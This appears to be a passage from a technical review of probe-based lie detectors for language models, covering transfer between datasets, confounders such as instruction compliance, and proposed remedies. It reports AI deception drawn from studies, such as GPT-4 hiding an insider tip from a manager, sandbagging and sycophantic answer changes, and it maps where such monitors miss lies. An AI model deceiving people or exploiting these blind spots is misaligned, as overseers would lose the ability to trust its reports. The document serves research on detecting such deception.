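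A model can encode a two-valued instruction along a line more easily than almost anything else, so near-perfect linear detection of that instruction is weak evidence about the geometry of lies.

The entropy hypothesis had the least support. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and earlier work had found that lying raises it. Kumar estimated entropy at the probe's layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate activation. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between entropy and probe score never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and its sign varied. Removing the part of the activations that entropy could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

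In eight of the twelve combinations, average entropy was between 10.7 and 11.9. If these figures use natural logarithms, they are close to 12.5, the entropy of a uniform guess over Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so the logit lens output may have been mostly noise. But the other four combinations led to the same result, so the rejection looks sound.

### What a weak top component means

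Kumar rejects the direction hypothesis partly because the top component is weak, but a linear probe on any number of components still reads a single direction. He defines the hypothesis with the formula for a logistic probe, and the full probe meets that definition almost perfectly on the factual questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

A single direction can separate honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly even when the top principal component does no better than chance. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation encodes the topic of a question, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 in both conditions. The second coordinate has a mean of −2 for honest answers and 2 for deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 around each mean. The first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second has a total variance of 5, so the top component is the topic, and its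 AUROC is 0.5. The direction (0, 1) has an AUROC of Φ(4/√2), or about 0.998. Adding the second component would therefore greatly improve a detector that used only the first, even though deception in this example has only one dimension.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also conclude that the variance a component explains doesn't predict its usefulness. They trained linear probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. A search that used labelled target examples found, on average, between 8 and 15 of the top 100 components that worked well on each target. The same number of components chosen by variance did as well on the easiest target but far worse on the other two. All their probes were linear, so the finding concerns which direction to use, and they leave nonlinear probes as an open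 question.

### A permutation test that misses a shared direction

Kumar also tested whether any component of the deceptive signal was larger than chance would produce. He computed the principal components of the differences between the deceptive and honest activations, then repeated the calculation 1,000 times with the signs of the differences flipped at random. A component counted as significant if its variance exceeded the 95th percentile of the randomised results. No component passed, either in the pooled data for the four models or in the separate datasets at 4B and 27B. He infers that deception consists of many features, each too weak to detect, and that probes succeed by adding them up.

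The test's result was almost guaranteed if each flip reversed a whole difference vector, as sign-flip tests normally do. The spread of the vectors around zero depends on products of their coordinates, which don't change when every sign in a vector is reversed. Most software also subtracts the average vector first, which makes the problem worse. This removes the consistent shift from honest to deceptive that a linear probe can use in the real data, but removes almost nothing from the randomised data, where the shifts nearly cancel in the average.

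Suppose that half of the differences between deceptive activations and their honest counterparts are (3, 1) and half are (3, −1), so every deceptive activation is exactly 3 higher on the first coordinate. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), leaves a variance of 0 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. Randomly flipping the signs of the original differences makes the first coordinate 3 or −3, with a variance of about 9. The largest real component has a variance of 1, far below the randomised value of 9, so the test detects nothing.

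Kumar's ratios of real to randomised variance all lie between 0.80 and 1.00, as this argument predicts. At 27B, a single component held 90% of the variance in the differences for factual questions and still failed the test. The absence of significant components is therefore weak evidence for many faint features. Kumar did not test the cone hypothesis, because he judged that the tests for a cone would be meaningless without a significant subspace.

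### Transfer between datasets

The transfer results are better evidence against a single learned direction. Each cell below gives the AUROC for the 4B model, followed by the 27B model.

| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on belief contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.512 / 0.460 | 0.215 / 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.982 / 1.000 | 0.854 / 0.222 |
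| Belief contradictions | 0.327 / 0.402 | 0.488 / 0.502 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

No probe reached 0.90 outside its own dataset at any model size, so the first prediction of the direction hypothesis failed. Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow, but the separation didn't increase steadily. Probes trained on factual questions scored about 0.22 on belief contradictions at 1B and 4B, 0.753 at 12B and 0.147 at 27B.

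One possible explanation for the failures is that the best layer for a probe differs between datasets. To test this, Kumar retrained the 12B and 27B probes on their original data at the target dataset's best layer. The average score outside the training dataset fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.663 at 12B and from 0.602 to 0.574 at 27B. The starting figures were meant to reproduce the transfer results, but those average only 0.575 and 0.418. Whichever figures are right, changing the layer did not make the probes transfer well.

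The failures do not rule out a universal probe, although Kumar concludes that they do. Suppose that lies about facts sit at (1, −0.5) and lies that contradict beliefs sit at (−0.5, 1), with the honest answers at the opposite points. A probe trained on the first kind, with weights (1, −0.5), gives the second kind of lie a score of −1 and its honest counterpart a score of 1, so it ranks them in reverse. But the weights (1, 1) give both kinds of lie 0.5 and both kinds of honest answer −0.5. A probe can therefore score far below chance on a new dataset even when the two datasets share a direction that neither reveals alone. Joint training could have found such a direction, but Kumar did not try it.

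### Pirates, poets and a change of layer

Kumar next had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and a robot, and tested the probes he had trained on plain answers. The average AUROC was 0.652 at 1B, 0.759 at 4B, 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B. He suggests that the larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probes had learned.

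Kumar then trained new probes at 4B and 27B on plain answers plus four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The 27B probe averaged 0.983 on the unseen styles. He concludes that the collapse at 27B came entirely from narrow training data.

Most of the recovery came with a change of layer, from layer 27 of the 27B model in the first experiment to layer 34 in the second. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the same four unseen styles. Of the total rise from 0.485 to 0.983, 0.436 therefore came with the change of layer and only 0.062 with the more varied training data.

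Kumar lists the change as a limitation and notes that the comparison within the second experiment is fair. But that comparison supports only the smaller claim that varied training data helps somewhat, mainly with sarcasm, where it raised the score from 0.793 to 0.932. Even without the extra data, larger models don't look more fragile in the second experiment, since the plain probe averaged 0.916 at 4B.

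The change of layer may not fully explain the recovery. At 4B, the plain probe's score on the robotic style rose from 0.542 in the first experiment to 0.993 in the second, and Kumar mentions a new layer only for 27B. Either way, a linear probe recovered most of its accuracy. A badly chosen direction or layer best explains the failure at layer 27, though the augmented probe may still be detecting a more robust trace of the instruction.

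### Comparisons where linear probes make mistakes

A harder test needs lies that linear probes often miss. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of a user's gender or of how to do something dangerous. To try to establish what the model believes, their benchmark compares its statements with the knowledge it shows elsewhere.

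Moustafa and colleagues used a quadratic probe as their nonlinear detector, which adds products of pairs of coordinates to the usual weighted sum. At the deeper of two layers in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, it averaged 0.39 across the four tests, against 0.46 for logistic regression. In Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe averaged 0.56 and the linear one 0.50. Nearly all of that gain came from denials of dangerous knowledge, where the score rose from 0.35, which is worse than chance, to 0.54, which is roughly chance. A linear variant that projects activations onto a plane, with one direction for truth and another for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, did slightly better than ordinary logistic regression in some Mistral tests. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests and conclude that more expressive probes help only in some cases.

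These scores had plenty of room to improve, so the lack of a consistent gain is stronger evidence than Kumar's result. But the probes were trained on one set of lies and tested on another. A nonlinear probe could represent the training lies better and still transfer badly, because it has more ways to fit quirks in its training data.

Moustafa and colleagues nearly ran a cleaner test. They appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No", split the activations from each test dataset in half, and trained a logistic probe on one half. In Mistral it scored 1.00 on two of the datasets and about 0.95 on a third. On the fourth, in which models choose wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, it scored only 0.75 to 0.82, and in Gemma only 0.61. They call these figures upper bounds, but that holds only for linear probes on that token. They didn't train a quadratic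 probe on the same halves, which would have shown whether the hazardous questions have some nonlinear structure.

Such a test should also give the probes the same inputs. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, the linear and neural-network detectors read the same six layers.

### Counting directions by removing them

If one direction separates lies from honest statements, a natural follow-up is whether others would do it too. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, investigated this with iterative null-space projection, a method that repeatedly finds a useful direction and deletes it. In each round, the researchers train a linear probe, scale its weights to a vector *u* of length 1, and replace every activation h with

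h′ = h − (u · h)u

Every activation now has a component of zero along *u*, so no later probe can use that direction. They then train another probe on the modified activations and repeat the process until accuracy falls to chance.

Boxo and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, four from the Qwen 2.5 family and two versions distilled for reasoning by DeepSeek. The models wrote arguments for correct and incorrect answers to MMLU questions, and the probes used the final token to tell the two apart. The study used the answer key to label arguments as deceptive and did not separately test what each model believed. Accuracy stayed below 70% for models under 3 billion parameters, reached about 80% for the larger Qwen models, and exceeded 90% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Unlike in Kumar's data, accuracy was near chance in early layers and peaked about two-thirds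 of the way through the network. This pattern fits better with the idea that telling good arguments from bad ones takes some computation.

Null-space projection took about 20 rounds to reduce accuracy to chance in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in the largest Qwen model and the larger DeepSeek model. Boxo and colleagues describe the directions it removed as encoding deception.

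The number of rounds of training a probe and removing its direction can exceed the number of dimensions that deception occupies. Suppose deception shifts activations by (1, 0), a single direction. A probe trained on limited data might learn the weights (0.8, 0.6). Removing that direction leaves a shift of (0.36, −0.48), which has a length of 0.6, so a second probe can still find most of the signal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a learned direction may be much further from the true one, and removing a single shift could take many rounds. The number of rounds would also vary with the amount of training data, even for the same model.

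The many rounds do show that linear information about the label is redundant, because deleting one probe's direction leaves enough for another probe to work. If someone tries to erase a property by removing one direction, monitors that use other directions could therefore still detect it. Moustafa and colleagues similarly report that their scores after null-space projection stayed close to those of ordinary logistic regression (0.82 against 0.84, for example, on lies in which the model had to convince a user of something about itself). They suggest that the signal is partly distributed.

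But redundancy doesn't show that the directions represent different kinds of lie, or that the model uses any of them. Boxo and colleagues present the method as a check that their probes detect deception and not a correlated feature, but it can't distinguish the two. A correlated feature, such as a less confident tone, could also spread across many directions and survive repeated deletion. They acknowledge that their explicit prompts strongly influence the results, and that asking for a wrong argument may not capture true deception.

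Null-space projection also cannot detect nonlinear encoding. If lies sat at two opposite corners of a square and truths at the other two, the first linear probe would already perform at chance, and the method would count zero directions.

### Curvature as a detector

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, tested curvature directly, but a different kind from that of the weekday circle. He followed the residual stream at each token from layer to layer and measured how far and how sharply this path turned. A concept could lie on a straight line at every layer while the path between layers bends, or lie on a curve while the path stays straight. He justifies the approach by arguing that linear probes may succeed because of artificial training setups, and that naturally arising deception may leave no convenient linear signal.

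The measurements build on his earlier paper, *Curved Inference* (2025). At each step *i* along the path, he calculates the size of the movement, which he calls salience (Sᵢ), and the curvature (κᵢ). Curvature is zero for a straight path and 1/r for a circle of radius r. He measures distances by their effect on the model's scores for output tokens, and then adds everything up as "semantic surface area":

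A′ = Σ (Sᵢ + γκᵢ), with γ = 1

Manson ran the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on five versions of a conversation in which a user asks whether the assistant should disclose an earlier recommendation. The versions differ in the assistant's previous thoughts and statement, which range from honest to malicious. He generated 100 replies to each version with each model, and three other language models judged how transparent each reply was and whether it was explanatory, evasive or manipulative.

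The design has some good controls. Manson matched the prompts for vocabulary and length, sampled the path after both the attention step and the feed-forward step of each layer, and adjusted surface area for reply length. He also compared replies to the same prompt, so differences between instructions can't explain his results, though they may explain Kumar's. He repeated the analysis on only the replies that all three judges labelled the same way, which left 201 of 500 for Llama and 293 of 500 for Gemma.

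In Llama, surface area differed between the judges' categories for all five prompts. Among replies to the deceptive prompt that the judges rated unanimously, it averaged 1,276 for the 40 rated low in transparency, 2,971 for the five rated medium and 2,396 for the two rated high. Concealment was therefore associated with less geometric activity, which seems to conflict with Manson's theory that sophisticated deception produces more complex paths.

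The results for Gemma were much weaker. All 61 unanimous replies to the deceptive prompt fell into the same category, so there was nothing to compare. For the honest prompt, the p-value fell from 0.555 to 0.048 when he kept only the unanimous replies, which he takes as a sign that cleaner labels reveal a real signal. But that test compares 60 replies with three. He also lists 20 primary tests and did not correct for their number. At the 5% level, 20 tests would produce one false positive on average if surface area were unrelated to the labels. The judges' agreement on transparency was also low, at 0.31 for Gemma and 0.36 for Llama on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

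Even the stronger Llama results can't be attributed to curvature. Surface area correlated above 0.99 with both of its components, curvature (how much the path bends) and salience (how far it moves), so their effects can't be separated in this study. The balance between the two is also arbitrary, since doubling every activation would double the salience and halve the curvature.

The largest gap is that Manson never trained a linear probe on the same replies, so his claim that geometry can reveal deception that linear methods would miss is untested. A pilot study on Llama-3.1-8B did compare local geometry with linear probes, and found that local geometry added nothing to the detection of deception or sycophancy. That study was unreviewed, and its forum's moderation system rejected it.

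## Whether a detector trained on one kind of lie catches others

A deployed monitor will encounter kinds of lies that its developers never collected, so its value depends on how well it transfers to them. Kumar's probes mostly transferred badly, but an earlier experiment had suggested that a linear probe trained on plain statements of fact could detect deception in quite different situations. Later studies attribute much of this disagreement to differences in the direction each probe learned from its training data.

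### The instruction-pair probe

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used instruction pairs to train their main probe in the earlier experiment. They inserted the same statement of fact as the model's reply to two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two conditions using the activations at each token of the statement. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe might read the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the statement true or false.

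The wording is identical in both conditions, so it can't reveal the label. But the label still records which instruction the model was given rather than whether it lied, and Kumar's labels for factual questions seem to have done the same.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on deception in pursuit of a goal. In one scenario, a model acting as a stock trader trades on an insider tip and has to explain the trade to a manager. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, report that GPT-4 claimed in this scenario to have relied on market analysis, after writing in its private notes that it should avoid admitting to the tip. Other tests covered role-play and sandbagging. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging, even though it was trained on trivia.

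The probe also fired on some completely honest replies, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider such probes robust enough to be a defence on their own. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work by Parrack and colleagues in which instruction-pair probes often flagged fiction and harmless role-play. A high AUROC doesn't rule out these false positives, because it compares honest and deceptive replies within one test. A deployed monitor with a single threshold would also have to avoid flagging the short stories that users request.

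The high scores don't carry over to every model and test either. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same default instructions with Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 0.984 on a game where the model must convince a user of something false. It scored 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on MASK questions, which pressure the model to deny facts it knows. Its average over ten datasets was 0.689.

### How affirmative statements select the wrong direction

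Research on true and false statements gives the clearest account of how a probe learns a bad direction. Earlier researchers had found that a classifier trained on affirmative statements, such as "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'", failed on negated ones, such as "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'". Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with a simple model of an activation h:

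h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p (the polarity) is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

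Ignoring μ, suppose the general direction is (1, 0) and the polarity-sensitive direction is (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns weights along (1, 2), because the true and false examples differ along that direction.

| Statement | Position | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
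| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe ranks negated statements in reverse. Joint training on both kinds finds (1, 0), which gets all four right.

With noisy data, no sensible training procedure would produce the better, general direction from affirmative statements alone, because that direction separates true from false less well on that data. If each coordinate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the weights (1, 2) reach an AUROC of 0.999 on affirmative statements, while the general direction, (1, 0), reaches only 0.92. On negated statements, the AUROC of the weights (1, 2) falls to 0.03. This reversal happens only if the second direction is the stronger one. With t_P = (0, c), the affirmative probe gives a true negated statement a score of 1 − c², which is negative only if c is greater than 1.

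Joint training also works only if the activations contain the general direction. If they contained only the polarity p and the product τp, a statement would be true when the two values matched, and no linear probe could detect this in both affirmative and negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions by least squares to simple, uncontroversial statements on six topics, which the models presumably know to be true or false. In Llama 3 8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements combined. When they left one topic out and tested on it, the general direction still scored close to 1 on both kinds of statement, while the polarity-sensitive direction scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families had a similar pair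 of directions. The general direction also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or", though it had been fitted to neither. A detector built from the two directions was 94% accurate on lies that models themselves produced in more realistic scenarios.

### Truth and obedience

Anything that correlates with truth in the training data can confound a probe as polarity does. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such confounders in eight earlier linear probes, including three from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

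The researchers had language models answer questions as 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. To establish what a model believes, they sampled five answers from it as an ordinary assistant and kept only questions on which those answers were correct. They counted any reply that contradicts this default belief as a lie, even if it fits the character. This definition is broader than usual, but they argue that users face the same false content either way.

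In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-pair probe separated the assistant's true replies from the characters' false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But every false reply followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both replies after the same character prompt, the score fell to 0.438. The score of a second probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on role-play scenarios, fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

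One likely reason is that the probes detect whether a reply complies with its instructions. To test this, the researchers paired sums with formatting instructions. For example, one prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", disobeys the instruction, while the incorrect reply, "[11]", obeys it. In most such pairs, seven of the eight probes scored the correct reply as more deceptive, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' third probe, built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?" Its AUROC was 0.956, but this doesn't count as a success because the probe ranked the characters' replies in reverse (0.196).

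To break the correlation, the researchers trained a linear probe on affirmative and negated facts, plus questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, and labelled every reply by whether it was factually correct. When both replies followed the same character prompt, this probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier one. It also scored 1.000 on the sums, but the researchers note that they designed its training data with that confounder in mind. The character result is stronger evidence that the probe generalises, because the training set contained no role-play of this kind.

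Their list of confounders is probably incomplete. In Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both replies followed a character prompt.

### Five types of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on a wider range of data in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their hypothesis is that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with statements that are true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, within a fictional world or as a matter of ethics.

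A probe trained on any one of the five types worked well on the other four. In four of the types, the user asks for a fact and the assistant states one, and transfer is easy when the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but all the lies followed one template, so the probe may have learned to detect the template instead of lying. Ying and colleagues' ethical examples are better evidence. Each pairs a description of an action with a reply that it is or isn't wrong, so a shared format can't easily explain why probes trained on the other types worked on them.

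The same probes failed on two datasets of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions with no context, to establish what it believed. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer, and counted the response as a lie if the model switched to that answer. In the honest examples, the same user favours the answer the model had already given.

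These labels assume that the model's belief stays the same when a Stanford physics professor disagrees with it. A model might instead treat the professor's view as evidence and change its estimate, in which case its new answer wouldn't be a lie. Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and did so more often when it was less confident, as one would expect if it gave some weight to expert opinion. Ying and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the analysis on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. This gives the labels some support, but a model that first answered correctly could still have changed its belief after the professor disagreed.

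In the other dataset, which has inverted expectations, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. The user expects a false statement, so the researchers count the true statement as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five truth types.

But a probe trained on all the datasets at once worked well on each, about as well as the best probe for that dataset. A single linear direction therefore separates honest from dishonest cases in every dataset. The earlier probes failed because their narrow training data led them to the wrong direction, not because the distinction is encoded nonlinearly or because every usable direction reverses between these contexts.

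It is less clear what the joint probe detects. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and another is +1 if the reply fits the user's expectations and −1 if it doesn't. In ordinary data, honest replies sit at (1, 1) and lies at (−1, −1), so a probe learns the weights (1, 1). With inverted expectations, the "honest" false statements sit at (−1, 1) and the "lying" true ones at (1, −1). The probe scores both 0, so it performs at chance, roughly as Ying and colleagues observed. Joint training then finds the weights (0, 1), which measure whether the reply fits expectations and ignore whether it is true.

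Von Klinski and colleagues label such cases the other way round. When an instruction demands a wrong answer, they count the correct answer as honest, so their joint training would find (1, 0). A probe that did perfectly by their standard would rank Ying and colleagues' inverted examples in reverse. No detector can satisfy both, and the choice between them is a decision about what to count as a lie. (Expectation can't be all that Ying and colleagues' joint probe measures, because the sycophantic lies and their honest counterparts both agree with the user.)

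### When two probes agree

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights. By this measure, many of Ying and colleagues' probes looked unrelated even when they transferred well. They found a much better predictor in the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

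The ordinary cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine between two probes can differ greatly. Suppose test activations have a variance of 100 on the first coordinate and 0.01 on the second, with no correlation between them. For probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), the ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101 ≈ −0.98, so the probes look nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine, which here weights each coordinate by its variance, is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.98. The probes' weights differ only on a coordinate that barely varies, so they rank the examples in almost the same order. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 coordinates, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions, so probes' weights can differ in many directions with little effect on their scores.

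The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, since its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. A probe trained on the test domain separates it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's must also do well, which makes the 0.98 less surprising. The measure is also of limited use as a forecast, because nobody can calculate it for a new kind of lie without first training a probe on that kind.

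The result still matters for claims about geometry. Nearly perpendicular weights are not evidence that a model represents two kinds of deception separately.

### Post-training, erasure and steering

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to make the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements together, then tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. The researchers suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In Qwen models, however, the shift appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily, and the probes transferred weakly to sycophantic lies even in the base models.

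Ying and colleagues adapted the null-space projection that Boxo and colleagues used to show that general and specific directions coexist. They first applied it to probes trained on all domains and found several general directions, the first of which was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions, they trained probes on single domains and found directions that were accurate in that domain but close to chance in others. Some of these domain-specific directions may reflect quirks of a dataset, since a language model wrote most of the statements, which the researchers acknowledge could introduce spurious features.

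They also tested whether the model uses the directions, this time in Llama 8B. They added a multiple of each direction at layer 15 while the model processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the domain-specific directions multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05, and the general direction multiplied them by about 0.93.

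Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. The effects are small, though, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which favors the factual directions. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. Questions that tend to elicit flattery might have given a different result.

### Transfer on Liars' Bench

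Moustafa and colleagues give the more pessimistic evidence. They tested their probes on four kinds of lie from a benchmark called Liars' Bench. Logistic regression averaged 0.47 and the quadratic probe 0.42 across the four tests and both probed layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Probes fitted within each dataset averaged 0.93.

The 0.93 is not directly comparable with the other two figures, because the within-dataset probes read a token after the follow-up question described earlier, while the ordinary probes average over the reply. A fairer comparison is with the transferred probe that reads the same follow-up token, which averaged 0.41. The gap between training within a dataset and training elsewhere is therefore slightly larger than it first appears.

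The logistic probes' average of 0.47 is near chance because it combines scores far above and far below chance. At the deeper layer, the logistic probe scored 0.84 on the game of convincing a user, 0.31 on wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, and as low as 0.13 on lies about the model's own knowledge. Moustafa and colleagues call such reversals "anti-transfer". In the negation example, a similar reversal came from a direction that training had favoured for the wrong reasons, and something similar could be happening here.

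Training on a wider variety of lies did not solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues compared probes trained on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best on any test. Joint training did succeed in Ying and colleagues' study, but their probe had trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on, while Moustafa and colleagues' mixture included none of the four kinds in its tests. The three kinds of lie in the mixture also came from a single dataset, so they may have shared confounders.

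Training a probe on more examples of one kind of lie doesn't help it catch other kinds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. Larger training sets lowered the scores on new kinds by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, perhaps because they fit the probe more closely to features of the kind used in training.

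### Choosing a better direction

Researchers have proposed several ways to find a direction that transfers. All of them keep the probe linear and change either its training data or the part of activation space it may use.

Natarajan and colleagues match the probe to the type of deception. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens, and found that the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts 2.5%. They infer that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. A simpler explanation is that the instruction supplies the label, so changing it changes what the probe learns to detect.

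They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. The single probe that did best on validation data raised the average AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. That last figure is optimistic because they picked each type by its score on the test data, and the highest of 16 noisy scores tends to be inflated.

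Two checks suggest that part of the gain is real. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it came first again on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a dataset for each type of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16. (If each comparison were a coin toss, 12 or more wins would happen about 4% of the time.)

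Natarajan and colleagues give an example that fits the idea that instruction-pair probes measure compliance. In a MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company, and a customer asks about software problems with the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly scored it as honest. They suggest that the standard probe may react to truth-telling when the role calls for a lie.

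Yoo and Skapars restrict the probe to a few principal components, which they choose with the search described earlier, using labelled target examples. On sandbagging, this raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.832, close to the 0.869 of a probe trained on sandbagging itself. The labels were essential, since choosing the components that the original probe relied on most, without target labels, did no better than using the full activation.

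To avoid using labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and had it judge how well the component would generalise. A probe on the 19 components the model rated highest scored 0.881 on insider trading reports, up from 0.706, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The method recovered most of the possible gain on insider trading reports and a quarter of it on sandbagging.

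In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) took the directions from characters instead. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and answer questions about disclosing awkward facts. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which these averages differed most. The first direction separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. They then trained probes on deception datasets as usual, but gave the probes only each activation's position along the top three directions.

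These probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had done worst. Some did worse on the dataset they were trained on, which is expected if the restriction removes features useful only on that dataset. The test sets are small, so individual gains may be noise. The smallest has 40 examples, which gives an AUROC near 0.7 a standard error of about 0.08.

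| Remedy | Needed in advance | Example of the gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with confounders removed | A list of likely confounders | 0.901 (best earlier probe) to 0.976 on characters' false replies |
| Instructions matched to the type of deception | The type of deception | 0.689 to 0.797 over ten datasets, with winners picked afterwards |
| Components selected with labels | Labelled examples of the target lies | 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging |
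| Components selected by a language model | Nothing about the target | 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging |
| Persona coordinates | A set of deceptive and honest characters | Better on most pairs of datasets |

The sizes of the gains can't be compared between rows because the models and tests differ, but the methods that work best tend to require knowing in advance what lies the detector will face. Removing confounders is the most promising exception, since a developer can do it without examples of those lies. However, it protects only against confounders that someone has thought of.

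### A general direction without a universal detector

Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist, and Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should not look for a universal detector. Both can be right, because the claim that some direction works on several known kinds of lie is rather weak.

Let v₁ to v_K be the average shifts from honest to deceptive activations for K kinds of lie. If none of these shifts is a weighted sum of the others, a single linear probe w can satisfy w · v_k = 1 for every kind. With 8,192 coordinates and a dozen kinds of lie, the shifts almost certainly meet this condition, even if the kinds have nothing in common. Such a probe is a sum of separate detectors, and Ying and colleagues suggest their general direction might work the same way.

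Combining unrelated detectors makes the result more sensitive to noise. Suppose that nine kinds of lie shift activations in nine perpendicular directions, each by six standard deviations. A probe trained on one kind detects that kind almost perfectly. If a probe weights all nine directions equally, its score shifts by only 6/√9 = 2 standard deviations for each kind, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. For a tenth kind, perpendicular to the others, its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

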